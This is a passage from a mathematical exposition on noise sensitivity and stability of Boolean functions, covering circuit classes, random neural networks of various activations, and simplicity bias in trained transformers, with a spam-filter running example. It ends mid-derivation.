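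The error term 4.8/√n is much too large. At 100 bits it is 48%, which would make the result useless for our spam filter. Comparing adjacent layers gives a better estimate. If a monotone f returns 1 at a string in layer 49, it must also return 1 at all 51 strings just above it. If the outputs on the middle layer are coin tosses, the chance that all 51 are 1 is 2^(−51), so practically every string in layer 49 gets −1. By symmetry, practically every string in layer 51 gets 1. A typical monotone function on 100 bits should therefore agree with majority except on the 8.0% of strings with exactly 50 ones, where its outputs are random. At 1% noise, the flip probability of such a function is about 5.8%, compared with 5.4% for majority on 101 bits.

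These functions are stable but hard to compute, unlike parity, which is easy to compute but sensitive to noise. Nearly all of these functions need about 10^27 gates on 100 bits because there are so many of them, by the same counting argument as before. Jukna also cites results by Ugol'nikov and Pippenger that no monotone function needs many more gates than that.

Some monotone functions are sensitive, including tribes and iterated majority. In *On the noise sensitivity of monotone functions*, Mossel and O'Donnell (2003) found monotone functions that are sensitive even to noise rates near n^(−1/2). No monotone function can be sensitive to much lower noise rates, because its total influence is at most about 0.8√n, and its flip probability at noise rate ε is at most ε times its total influence.

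The result also depends on how one draws the function. In a uniformly drawn monotone function, the minimal inputs on which it returns 1 typically fill about half the middle layer. *On Dedekind's problem, a sparse version of Sperner's theorem* (2024) shows that almost all monotone functions with far fewer of these minimal inputs still have them in three central layers, as long as the number is not too small. Talagrand drew monotone functions differently, by choosing about 2^√n random lists of √n features each and returning 1 if the input contains every feature on at least one list. With about 100 features, that means some 1,000 lists of ten. *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* uses these functions because they are about as noise sensitive as monotone functions can be. Hand-written filter rules are closer to Talagrand's functions than to a uniform draw, although they usually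 have fewer and shorter lists.

### Functions of a few bits

Suppose that the spam filter looks at only k of its features and its answers on them are coin tosses. The other features can't affect the output, so the average flip probability is that of a random function on k bits,

(1 − (1 − ε)^k)/2.

For k = 5 and ε = 0.01, the average flip probability is 2.5%, whether the message has 101 features or a million. The flip probability varies more among functions of five bits than among random functions of many bits, but its standard deviation is still only about 0.3 percentage points. The highest value is 4.8%, for parity on five bits. For any fixed k the class is stable, because the total influence of a function of k bits is at most k.

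If k grows with n, however slowly, stability is lost. The average flip probability tends to 1/2 at every fixed noise rate, and a random function of k bits becomes sensitive with probability tending to 1. At 1% noise, a random function of just 18 bits changes its output 8.3% of the time on average, more than any threshold function can on any number of bits.

A function is stable if it can be computed by reading few bits, even if the choice of bits depends on the input. A decision tree is a deterministic version of the bit-by-bit algorithms in the revealment test. If it reads at most ten features on any input and noise changes none of them, it follows the same path and gives the same answer. Its flip probability at 1% noise is at most 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, even though the tree may use up to 1,023 different features.

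The table compares the classes on 100 bits. For the number of threshold functions, it uses the upper bound 2^(n² + O(n)) from an exercise in O'Donnell.

| Class on 100 bits | Number of functions | Flip probability at 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 2^(1.3 × 10^30) | 31.7% for almost all |
| Monotone functions | at least 2^(10^29) | about 5.8% for almost all |
| Threshold functions | roughly 2^(10,000) | at most 8.0% for all |
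| Functions of 5 bits | fewer than 2^59 | 2.5% on average, at most 4.8% |

The size of a class is a poor guide to its stability. There are far more monotone functions than threshold functions, yet a typical monotone function is as stable as majority. The table's bounds cover every threshold function and every function of five bits, but only typical monotone functions, and a monotone function that someone designed or trained may not be typical.

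### Circuits of constant depth

The last class limits circuit depth, the largest number of gates on a path from an input to the output. AND and OR gates can now have any number of inputs, and NOT gates are not counted. Tribes has depth two because it is an OR of ANDs.

At depth two, we can bound the flip probability directly. Let f be an OR of ANDs, each of which reads at most w bits. Whenever f returns 1, some AND is satisfied, and flipping a bit outside that AND leaves f at 1, so at most w bits are pivotal. Each edge of the hypercube between the two classes has exactly one end where f returns 1, so the total influence is at most 2w times the probability that f returns 1. The flip probability is at most ε times the total influence. For the filter with 20 lists of five features, which flags 47% of messages, this gives a bound of 4.7% at 1% noise, compared with a true flip probability of 3.3%.

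Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved in 1989 that functions with small circuits of any constant depth have nearly all their Fourier weight at low degrees. Later researchers refined this result, showing that a function computed by a circuit with s gates and depth d has all but a small fixed share of its weight at degrees up to a constant times (log s)^(d−1).

The proof leaves each bit free with a small probability p and fixes the rest at random. Håstad's switching lemma shows that an OR of short ANDs then almost always becomes a decision tree that reads very few bits. Such a tree can also be written as an AND of short ORs, which merges with the AND gates in the layer above and makes the circuit one layer shallower. After d − 1 repetitions, the share of free bits is about 1/(log s)^(d−1), and the remaining function reads very few of them. A parity of many more than (log s)^(d−1) bits would still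 have many free bits. So f must have little weight on such parities, because otherwise the remaining function would have to depend on many bits, which it almost never does.

Constant-depth circuits are still not stable as a class. If the number of gates grows like a power of n, the theorem allows weight at degrees up to about (log n)^(d−1), which eventually exceeds the crossover degree 1/(2ε) for any fixed noise rate ε. The weight of tribes does move to higher degrees as its lists lengthen, though at 1% noise a balanced tribes function on a million bits still changes its answer only about 10% of the time. For these circuits, the flip probability does tend to 0 as n grows if ε falls faster than 1/(log n)^(d−1).

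Depth also changes which functions a small circuit can compute. Parity has all its weight at degree n, so a circuit of constant depth d and size s can compute it only if (log s)^(d−1) is at least of order n, which requires exponentially many gates. Jukna points out that at depth two, each AND in a formula for parity must read all n bits and so accepts a single string. For 101 bits, the formula needs 2^100 ANDs, while a deeper circuit needs about 400 gates. Small constant-depth circuits cannot compute majority either, because the concentration of weight limits their total influence to a power of log s, and majority's total influence is about 0.8√n. These circuits therefore cannot compute majority, the standard example of a stable function, or parity, the standard example of a sensitive one, but they can compute tribes, which is sensitive only when n is enormous.

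## Is a neural network with random weights noise sensitive?

A neural network that takes bits as input and assigns each input to one of two classes computes a Boolean function. Its weights, the numbers that determine which function it computes, usually start random, and training then adjusts them. An untrained network therefore computes a random Boolean function, though not one drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions. Whether it is noise sensitive depends mostly on its depth (the number of layers) and on the function each neuron applies to its input.

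Jonasson and colleagues analyse a network with n input bits and n neurons in each hidden layer. Each neuron uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the n values in the layer below, then outputs the sign of that sum. This sign activation makes every neuron a threshold function and every layer a string of n bits. The weights are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the neurons have no biases (constants added to the sum). An output stage, typically one more neuron of the same kind, computes the answer from the last hidden layer.

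### How one layer spreads a difference

Take two inputs x and y that differ in a share v of their bits, and one neuron in the first layer. Its sums for x and for y are both Gaussian. Weights on bits where x and y agree add the same amount to both sums, and weights on the other bits add opposite amounts, so the two sums have correlation 1 − 2v. As in the calculation for majority, two such Gaussians have different signs with probability arccos(1 − 2v)/π. A half-angle formula turns this into

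g(v) = (2/π) arcsin √v.

For majority this was a limit for large n, but with Gaussian weights it is exact for every n.

The neurons of a layer have independent weights, so the number that give different outputs for x and y follows a binomial distribution with mean n × g(v). In a wide layer, the share that differs is close to g(v), with a typical error of at most 0.5/√n. The next layer has new independent weights, and the chance that one of its neurons gives different outputs for x and y depends only on how many of its inputs differ, so the same map g applies again.

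If 1% of the input bits differ, about 6.4% of the neurons differ in the first layer, then 16.3%, 26.4%, 34.4%, 39.9% and 43.5% in the next five, and the share approaches 50% with depth. For small v, g(v) is about (2/π)√v, so each layer roughly takes the square root of the difference, which greatly enlarges small differences. With a million neurons per layer, flipping a single input bit changes about 640 neurons in the first layer, 1.6% of them in the second, 8.1% in the third and 41% by the seventh. Near one half, the slope of g is 2/π, so each layer removes about a third of the remaining gap to 50%.

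### Deep networks

Jonasson and colleagues prove that the network is noise sensitive if its depth tends to infinity with n, however slowly. If the noise rate εₙ also falls with n, the theorem requires the depth to grow faster than ln(1/εₙ) and nεₙ to tend to infinity. Deep sign networks are thus sensitive to noise rates down to the scale 1/n, like uniformly random functions.

The layer map gives an annealed result, the chance that a randomly drawn network separates two given inputs. Anyone who uses a network has a single one with fixed weights, so they need a quenched result. The quenched result follows easily from the annealed one when the output stage is a neuron without a bias. Reversing every input bit then reverses every neuron, so f(−x) = −f(x), and the network gives each answer on exactly half of the inputs. Its covariance is therefore the average of f(x)f(x'). Averaged over networks,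 this covariance tends to 0, so nearly all networks have a covariance close to 0, as with uniformly random functions.

For other output stages, quenched sensitivity still holds at every sufficient depth, but annealed sensitivity can fail if the network is extremely deep. If two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer, they also do so in every later layer, and the same holds for opposite values. In each layer, the chance that a pair's values become identical or opposite is at least 2^(−(n−1)), so after many more than 2^n layers this has happened to nearly every pair. If the output stage gives opposite strings the same answer, the network is then almost constant, and its weights decide whether the constant is 1 or −1. Annealed sensitivity may fail at a smaller depth, but that depth must still grow exponentially with n.

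The theorem does not need uniform inputs or independent flips. For any two fixed inputs that are neither equal nor opposite, the covariance of their outputs over the random weights tends to 0, so the result also covers inputs such as real messages or scanned digits. Jonasson and colleagues also fix an input and look at all strings that differ from it in exactly k bits, for any k from 1 to n − 1. The share of these strings that the network puts in the other class tends to one half. Even when k = 1, about half of the n strings are in the other class, as they are for a random function.

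If our spam filter were a deep, untrained network of this kind with 101 neurons per layer, its average flip probability at 1% noise would be about 32%, the same as for a uniformly random function.

Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020), in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, make the link with random functions exact by taking the limits in a different order. They fix the number of input bits, make the layers infinitely wide and then let the depth grow. In the limit, a sign network computes a function drawn uniformly from the odd functions, those with f(−x) = −f(x). If the input also contains a constant 1, the draw is uniform over all Boolean functions, and the average covariance is the (1 − ε)^n − 2^(−n) found earlier. The distribution is the same if every layer reuses the weights of the first.

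### Shallow networks

Jonasson and colleagues also prove that a network of bounded depth is noise stable if its output stage is noise stable. Because g(v) tends to 0 as v does, a small enough difference stays small through any fixed number of layers. With one output neuron and no hidden layers, the network is a random threshold function, and its flip probability at light noise is about (2/π)√ε. Each hidden layer adds another square root to this dependence on ε.

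Noise stability requires only that some noise rate keep the flip probability small, however low that rate is. To keep the flip probability of a wide sign network at 5%, the noise rate can be 0.6% without hidden layers. It must be about 1 in 11,000 with one hidden layer, about 2 × 10^(−8) with two, and about 3 × 10^(−59) with five. At the rate for five layers, no network will ever be wide enough for the noise to have a reasonable chance of flipping even one input bit. A sign network with five hidden layers therefore meets the definition of noise stable, but at a noise rate of 1% its output changes 43.5% of the time.

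Total influence shows the same effect. Flipping one of the n input bits changes the output with probability of order 1/√n in a network with no hidden layers, n^(−1/4) with one, and n^(−1/8) with two. The total influence therefore grows like n^(1/2), n^(3/4) and n^(7/8), getting closer to the n/2 of a random function with each added layer.

### Neurons with similar weights

Training makes weights depend on one another. Jonasson and colleagues use a simplified model of this, in which the weight that neuron i puts on input j is √ρ times a Gaussian number shared by all the neurons in the layer, plus √(1 − ρ) times a Gaussian number of its own. Each neuron still separates two inputs with probability g(v), but the neurons now tend to do so together.

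At ρ = 1, all the neurons in the first layer compute the same threshold function, and every later layer outputs either that function's value or its negation. If the output stage is a neuron without a bias, the flip probability at 1% noise is 6.4% at any depth. When ρ is slightly below 1, two similar inputs usually produce nearly identical layers and soon identical ones, and all later layers are then identical too. When ρ is lower, the share of differing neurons occasionally makes large jumps, and it almost always reaches one half before zero.

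By the theorem, the network is stable if ρ is above 1 − ln ln n/(18 ln n), provided that the output stage behaves like a majority or the depth is at least (ln n)^(1/4). It is sensitive if ρ stays above some positive constant and below 1 − 4(ln ln n)³/ln n, given enough depth and a suitable output stage. With a million neurons per layer, the condition for stability is ρ > 0.989. The condition for sensitivity cannot be met at that width, since 4(ln ln n)³ exceeds ln n until n is about 10^700. Jonasson and colleagues remark that many of their bounds are far from optimal, so the thresholds are a poor guide to where networks of ordinary size change from stable to sensitive. They also do not expect trained weights to be correlated in quite this way.

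### Filters that slide along the input

Many image classifiers use convolution, which applies one small filter at every position of the image. In the simplified version that Jonasson and colleagues study, the input is a row of bits, and each neuron takes the majority of three neighbouring values in the layer below. The stride is the number of places the filter moves from one neuron to the next.

At stride 3 the groups of three do not overlap, and the network is iterated majority, which is noise sensitive. At stride 1 it is noise stable. Two equal neighbours form a majority in any group that contains both, so they keep their value from layer to layer and bits beyond them have no effect. The final output is the value of the equal pair nearest the centre. With probability 3/4 this pair includes the central bit, and on average the output depends on a stretch of only 3.7 bits. At 1% noise the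 output changes at most 3.6% of the time, whatever the depth.

At stride 2, neighbouring groups share one value, and the network is noise sensitive again. The proof uses the revealment test, with an algorithm similar to the one for iterated majority. It guarantees that revealment falls by only about 6 parts in 10^14 for every three layers, so it doesn't usefully estimate how deep a network must be before noise scrambles its output.

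The same division between stride 1 and longer strides holds for majorities of any larger odd number of neighbours. With three neighbours, random filter weights change little, because a weighted vote of three values is either a plain majority or a copy of one value, possibly reversed, and a copying layer can be skipped. The network with stride 2 remains sensitive as long as each layer has a fixed positive chance of being a plain majority.

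### Adding random biases

Most real networks have biases. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, gives each neuron a random Gaussian bias whose variance is c times that of the weighted sum. The bias adds the same amount for both inputs, which raises the correlation of the two totals from 1 − 2v to 1 − 2v/(1 + c). The layer map becomes

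g_c(v) = (2/π) arcsin √(v/(1 + c)).

This map is still very steep near zero, so small differences still grow, but they now settle at a value v_c below one half. This value is 43% for c = 0.1 and 21% for c = 1. With c = 1, an initial difference of 1% grows to 4.5%, 9.6%, 14.1% and 17.1% in successive layers before settling at 21%. The difference settles at v_c for any two different inputs, even unrelated or opposite ones.

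In the annealed sense the network is no longer noise sensitive, because the covariance tends to 1 − 2v_c, which is 0.58 for c = 1, while the quenched covariance still tends to 0. Jonasson explains the difference by calculating how much the average output varies from one network to another. If the inputs are not concentrated on a few strings, the variance of this average also tends to 1 − 2v_c, so it accounts for the whole annealed covariance.

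A fixed network therefore favours one class, and which one depends on its weights. For c = 1, a network's average output is typically about 0.76 away from zero, so a typical network gives the same answer to about 88% of inputs. As our spam filter, it would flag about 88% of messages or about 12%. Noise changes its answer about 21% of the time, which is the chance that two unrelated messages get different answers (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). Once we know which class the network favours, knowing its answer to the original message doesn't help us predict its answer to the garbled one. The random functions built from biased coins behave the same way.

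The result holds when the depth grows faster than ln ln n but is at most e^(ρ√n), where ρ is now a small positive constant. When the noise is close to 1/n, this lower limit is much smaller than the earlier theorem's ln(1/εₙ), as expected if each layer takes a square root. Biases also remove the need to exclude pairs of opposite inputs, which always get opposite answers in a network without biases.

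### ReLU networks

Engineers rarely use sign activations because they make training hard. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) study wide networks with ReLU activations in the hidden layers and a sign at the end, again with Gaussian weights.

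Their analysis follows the correlation t between the sums that two inputs produce. Without biases, each ReLU layer changes t into

Ψ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t) × t)/π.

This is never smaller than t, so a ReLU layer never makes two inputs less correlated. The same holds with biases. The network classifies two inputs differently with probability arccos(t)/π, where t is now the correlation at the output. At every depth, this probability is at most arccos(1 − 2ε)/π, the limiting flip probability of majority. The table compares the two activations in wide networks without biases, at 1% noise.

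| Hidden layers | Sign | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 43.5% | 5.7% |

The sign and ReLU activations respond differently to small changes in sums near zero. If two similar inputs give a neuron sums just above and just below zero, the sign activation returns 1 and −1, the largest difference possible. The ReLU outputs differ by no more than the sums do.

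Very deep ReLU networks are the opposite extreme from very deep sign networks. Mozeika and colleagues show that ReLU networks compute only constant functions in the limit of infinite depth. Convergence is slow, and it takes about 250 hidden layers to bring the probability that 1% noise flips the output down to 1%. At that depth, even two unrelated inputs get different outputs only a little over 1% of the time.

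De Palma and colleagues measure stability by counting the bit flips needed to change a network's classification. For an n-bit input, the nearest input that a random ReLU network classifies differently is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. If the bits are flipped one by one in random order, the average number of flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to n. For a uniformly random function, the corresponding averages are one and two.

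Each flip changes the network's output sum by a random amount whose variance is at most 4/n times the variance of the sum. If the changes are independent, their total is as large as the sum after about n/4 flips. In simulations with two hidden layers, the answer changed after about n/3 random flips. An opponent who picks the best of n possible flips at each step makes each change about √(2 ln n) times larger than a random flip would. These changes also all push the sum in the same direction, so a number of flips of order √(n/ln n) is enough to change the answer.

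For our 101 features, the formula gives about 1.9 well-chosen flips to change the answer, compared with roughly 34 random ones. De Palma and colleagues checked short inputs by exhaustive search and found that flipping a single well-chosen bit changed the answer for 38% of random 100-bit inputs. These networks are stable against random noise, although one well-chosen flip often changes their answer.

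Parity has a very short description, but a random ReLU network computes it with probability exponentially small in n, because flipping any one input bit changes parity's value.

### Order and chaos

Two years earlier, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, had described both kinds of behaviour in one framework. They follow the correlation between two inputs through the layers of a wide random network and look at the slope of the layer map at correlation 1, where the inputs coincide. If the slope is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. If it is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and similar inputs move apart until their correlation settles at a lower value. With the S-shaped activation tanh, larger weights push a network towards chaos and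 larger biases push it towards order. Networks with sign activations are always chaotic because their slope is infinite. ReLU networks are never chaotic because their slope is 1 without biases and below 1 with them. In a chaotic tanh network with slope χ, a tiny difference v grows by a factor of about χ per layer and needs around ln(1/v)/ln χ layers to become large, whereas a sign network needs only about ln ln(1/v). Chaotic networks with biases settle at a correlation above zero, the counterpart of Jonasson's v_c, unless the weights are too large relative to the biases.

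A tanh network with a fixed number of layers is still noise stable, because its slope is finite. But De Palma and colleagues point out that the whole network's slope can grow exponentially with depth, and the distance to the nearest differently classified input shrinks accordingly.

Small networks follow the same pattern less sharply. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew random weights 100 million times for tanh networks with ten layers and 40 neurons in each hidden layer. They recorded which functions of seven bits the networks computed. With larger weights, the networks were more chaotic and much more often computed complex functions, meaning those whose table of 128 outputs is hard to compress. With ReLU activations, the size of the weights made almost no difference.

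Even the most chaotic of these networks gave a distribution over functions that was far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average function. A compressible function can still be noise sensitive, as parity is, but this gap is a reason not to apply the uniform limit to a network with 40 neurons per layer.

### Spiking networks

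Spiking networks imitate how nerve cells signal. Each neuron adds up its input over several time steps, fires when the total passes a threshold, and then subtracts the threshold from the total. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, prove that such a network with random weights and a fixed number of layers rarely changes its answer when up to about √n of its n input bits flip. Their proof uses the same kind of layer-by-layer count as that of Jonasson and colleagues. A neuron that either fires or stays silent is close to a sign neuron, so these networks are stable because their depth is fixed, and the bound gets worse as layers are added.

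The theorem is weaker than noise stability as defined here, because the noise rate it allows falls like 1/√n instead of staying fixed as n grows. It does imply that most of the Fourier weight lies at degrees up to about √(n ln n), a vanishing share of the n possible degrees. In simulations of five-layer networks with 100 to 10,000 inputs, Araya and colleagues found that increasing depth raised the flip probability more than increasing the number of time steps did, but less than the bound suggests.

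They also trained three-layer spiking networks to classify images, then flipped each component of the test images with a probability between 1/n and 1/√n. For MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, that is between 0.13% and 3.6%. The trained network reached 98% training accuracy and changed its answers much less often than untrained ones. Training helped less on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where training accuracy was only 84%. These tests used images from the datasets, whereas the flip probability defined earlier averages over all strings.

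### Weights that know nothing about the data

The theorems about random networks apply to a wide range of inputs because, with Gaussian weights, the chance of separating two strings depends only on how many bits they differ in. Training removes this symmetry. A trained network can ignore pixels irrelevant to the task and depend heavily on others, so the number of flipped bits no longer determines how far the difference spreads.

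The restriction to bits matters less than the assumptions about width. De Palma and colleagues note that their results also hold for real-valued inputs of a fixed length, with squared distance in place of the number of flips. Most of the proofs, however, treat layers as infinitely wide or let n tend to infinity. This is a good approximation for the simple averages, and in the experiments of De Palma and colleagues it was accurate from about 100 neurons per layer.

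Jonasson and colleagues leave open how training affects noise sensitivity. They imagine a sign network that computes a noise stable function, and a second network of the same kind, deep and with random weights, that is trained on the first network's outputs. The second network is almost certainly noise sensitive at the start. Once it has seen every possible input and learned the correct output for each, it computes the stable function. They ask when during training it becomes stable, and whether it can switch back and forth on the way.

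## Do trained networks learn noise-sensitive functions?

Trained networks seldom compute noise-sensitive functions. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. When the function to be learned is noise sensitive, the examples contain almost no signal that gradient descent can follow. When many functions fit the examples, networks tend to learn one whose output rarely changes if a single input bit flips.

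Jonasson and colleagues imagined a network that starts out noise sensitive and becomes stable during training. But in experiments, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, start out stable and become less so, to the extent the task requires.

### What the examples reveal

Suppose we want to recover a spam filter f from labelled messages drawn uniformly. Each Fourier coefficient of f is an average over inputs, so we can estimate it by averaging over the examples. Zhao describes a learner that estimates every coefficient below some degree, combines the terms into a polynomial g, and outputs the sign of g. Wherever that sign is wrong, f and g differ by at least 1. The learner's error rate is therefore at most the average of (f − g)², which is the sum of the squared errors in the estimates plus the weight of f at the degrees left out.

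The method works for stable functions because they have little weight at high degrees. The computation it requires depends on the number of coefficients. With 101 features, there are 5,152 coefficients of degree 2 or less and 83 million of degree 5 or less.

A noise-sensitive function on many bits has almost no Fourier weight at low degrees, so this learner, which sums low-degree terms, can recover almost none of it. On 101 bits, a random function's coefficients have magnitude about 2^(−50). Distinguishing one from zero takes about 2^101 examples, which is the number of possible inputs.

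Gradient descent has no fixed cut-off in degree, but it needs a large enough gradient to start learning. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) bounds this gradient for the parity of k of the n input bits, in a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Averaged over random starting weights, its size is at most e^(−k/9) if k is at least 72 ln(6mnσ), where σ sets the scale of the weights. With 1,000 neurons, σ = 1 and the parity of all 1,200 input bits, the bound is about 10^(−58), far below a computer's rounding error. For the same m and σ, the condition on k limits the bound to parities of more than 1,000 bits.

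### Functions built in layers

Several theories credit the success of deep learning to hierarchical structure in data, such as strokes that form letters and letters that form words. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, show that one natural kind of hierarchy produces noise-sensitive functions. This kind of hierarchy splits the input bits into separate blocks, applies a function to each block, and feeds the results into further functions until one value is left. No bit or intermediate result enters more than one function. Iterated majority is an example.

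The proof follows a correlation through the layers. Call the share of a function's variance at degree 2 or above its non-linearity, η. If the inputs of a function have correlation ρ with their noisy copies, its degree-1 terms keep a factor of ρ and all the others keep at most ρ². The output's correlation is then at most

(1 − η)ρ + ηρ².

For majority on three bits, η is 1/4, so the bound is 3ρ/4 + ρ²/4, slightly above the exact value of 3ρ/4 + ρ³/4. When every function in the hierarchy has non-linearity at least η, applying the bound at each level shows that the correlation falls exponentially with depth. The functions may differ from one another and need not be balanced.

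Each function combines at least two values, so a hierarchy on n bits has depth at most log₂ n. A correlation that decays exponentially in depth therefore usually decays like a power of n. For iterated majority, it falls like n^(−0.26). The correlation falls much faster, to at most ρ^(2^d) at depth d, if no function in the hierarchy correlates with any single one of its inputs, as with parities.

Li and Mossel also give an example where this argument fails. Each function outputs x₁ + 10 × Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃), which encodes both its first input and a majority vote. This output takes four values and is far from linear. Repeating the function through the layers carries the first bit to the top unchanged, so the final output stays correlated with its noisy copy at any depth. They prove a second theorem for real-valued functions, with a stronger condition that excludes this example. Layers in real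 networks pass on many numbers and share their inputs, so they can carry a stable feature upwards in the same way.

Li and Mossel consider a balanced hierarchical function f of n^(1/3) bits, with depth of order log n, applied to some n^(1/3) of n input bits. The learner knows f but not which bits it uses. It sees no individual examples and can only make statistical queries, which return approximate averages over the data. The learning is agnostic, meaning that the labels need not exactly match any function of this kind and the learner has to come close to the best one. Li and Mossel prove that even a small advantage over guessing requires either at least n^(c log n/log log n) queries, for some constant c, or a query whose allowed error is at most the inverse of that number. This bound grows faster than any power of n. They prove the same kind of bound for percolation crossings.

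With clean labels the task can be much easier. In iterated majority with eight rounds, each of the 6,561 bits has a correlation of 1/256 with the output, which becomes detectable after about 65,000 examples. The lower bound depends on labels that hide this correlation.

Li and Mossel also apply an earlier theorem to gradient descent with random noise added to each step. It covers fully connected networks whose starting weights treat all inputs alike, and half of the input bits are irrelevant to the target. The error stays near 50% as long as

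γ t A √E × (correlation bound) is much smaller than σ,

where γ is the step size, t the number of steps, A the cap on the gradient, E the number of connections and σ now the size of the added noise. For iterated majority on 531,441 bits, the correlation bound is roughly 1/32, ignoring constants. A few dozen times more steps are enough to escape the theorem. For hierarchies of parities the bound shrinks exponentially in n, and no realistic amount of training would escape it. Li and Mossel mention recent proofs that gradient descent does learn some hierarchical functions, but those proofs cover the range where the functions resemble noise-stable ones.

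### A preference for low sensitivity

Most training sets specify very few of a function's values, so the result also depends on which functions a network tends to learn. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a memory. They measured total influence divided by the number of bits, which is the chance that flipping a randomly chosen bit changes the output. For a random Boolean function, this is about 1/2. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were mostly far below 1/2, and LSTMs were between transformers and random functions. With the usual starting weights, both were low, and transformers were lower.

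Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 strings of 40 bits, labelled each by a coin toss, and trained transformers and LSTMs until they made no errors on them. There are about 10^12 such strings, so the labels fix the function on only about a billionth of its inputs. A function drawn uniformly from all those that fit the labels would have a sensitivity of almost exactly 1/2. Over 20 such datasets, with 100 runs of each network, sensitivity rose gradually during training, and the transformers learned much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did. Sensitivity also rose gradually in training on two collections of film reviews, which the networks learned to classify as positive or negative.

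This preference helps when the target is simple. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the transformers still learned functions of a few bits almost perfectly, while the LSTMs memorised the wrong labels.

Parity of the whole input was the standard example of a function that transformers failed to learn. Researchers knew of weights that make a transformer compute it, yet training did not find them. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) argues that training fails because, on long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only in a sharp minimum, where a tiny change to the weights ruins the fit. The paper adds that whether a bias towards low sensitivity helps on real data depends on how sensitive the task is.

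Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replace the average with a count of the inputs that have no pivotal bit, meaning that no single bit flip changes the output. They prove that for a transformer with L layers that represents each symbol by D numbers, almost every choice of weights gives at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs of length N bits, for all sufficiently large N. For D = 768 and L = 12, that is about N^27. The weights that produce functions with fewer such inputs therefore have zero volume, so random starting weights almost surely do not produce these functions.

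| Function of N bits | Total influence | Inputs with no pivotal bit | Did trained transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | N | none | no |
| First bit | 1 | none | yes, at moderate lengths |
| Majority | about 0.8√N | nearly all | yes, at moderate lengths |

This property differs from noise sensitivity. The first bit is a dictator function, and no balanced function is more stable, yet the theorem excludes it along with parity because flipping the first bit always changes the output. The theorem requires one fixed set of weights to work at every length, and an attention layer averages over the whole input, so a single symbol's effect tends to shrink as the input grows. The transformers learned the first bit reliably at the lengths in the experiments, so the theorem only partly explains why parity is difficult.

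The bias toward low sensitivity does not simply reflect how common such functions are. On average, a uniformly random Boolean function has only one input with no pivotal bit, and about 37% of these functions have no such input. A random transformer on long inputs almost surely has many such inputs. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers' sensitivities were heavily concentrated near zero both before and after training. Even the transformers trained on parity did not match its sensitivity profile, in which every bit of every input is pivotal.

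### Noise stability in language models

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* that total influence, which machine-learning papers call average sensitivity, is the wrong measure of simplicity for transformers. It measures the effect of flipping one bit, which has no natural counterpart when inputs are real numbers, as they are inside a network. They also argue that it does not explain why a language model's output depends mainly on a few tokens, the words or pieces of words the model reads.

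To measure this dependence, they ran GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on sequences of 256 tokens and averaged the size of the output's gradient with respect to each token's representation. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, and every token had some influence.

Haris and colleagues compare this with Friedgut's theorem, which says that a Boolean function with small total influence nearly agrees with a function of few bits. They calculate that the theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens with a tenth of the influence each, and conclude that it is too loose. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the influences add up to the total, so at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of it in any model. The profiles show strong concentration, since five such tokens hold half of the influence, but this finding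 about influence gives no reason by itself to prefer another measure.

Their alternative is noise stability with Gaussian inputs. Let X be a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, let Z be a fresh list of the same kind, and set Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z. The noise stability of f is

Stab(f) = average of f(X)f(Y).

Y has the same distribution as X, and each of its numbers has correlation ρ with the original, so ρ corresponds to 1 − 2ε. A noise rate of 1% therefore corresponds to ρ = 0.98. At that rate, bit noise flips one bit in 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas Gaussian noise shifts every number by about 0.2. The spectral formula carries over with Hermite polynomials in place of parities, so stability is again the sum of ρ^k W_k over all degrees k. Unlike the covariance, this sum includes the k = 0 term, which is the square of the mean, so a constant function counts as perfectly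 stable.

As for Boolean functions, high stability limits the weight at high degrees. Suppose that the stability of f is at least 1 − δ times its mean square, and let w be the share of its weight at degree T or above. Noise preserves at most all of the weight below T and at most a fraction ρ^T of the rest, so

1 − δ ≤ (1 − w) + ρ^T w, and therefore w ≤ δ/(1 − ρ^T).

To guarantee that w is at most some tolerance τ larger than δ, we need ρ^T ≤ 1 − δ/τ, or

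T ≥ ln(1 − δ/τ)/ln ρ.

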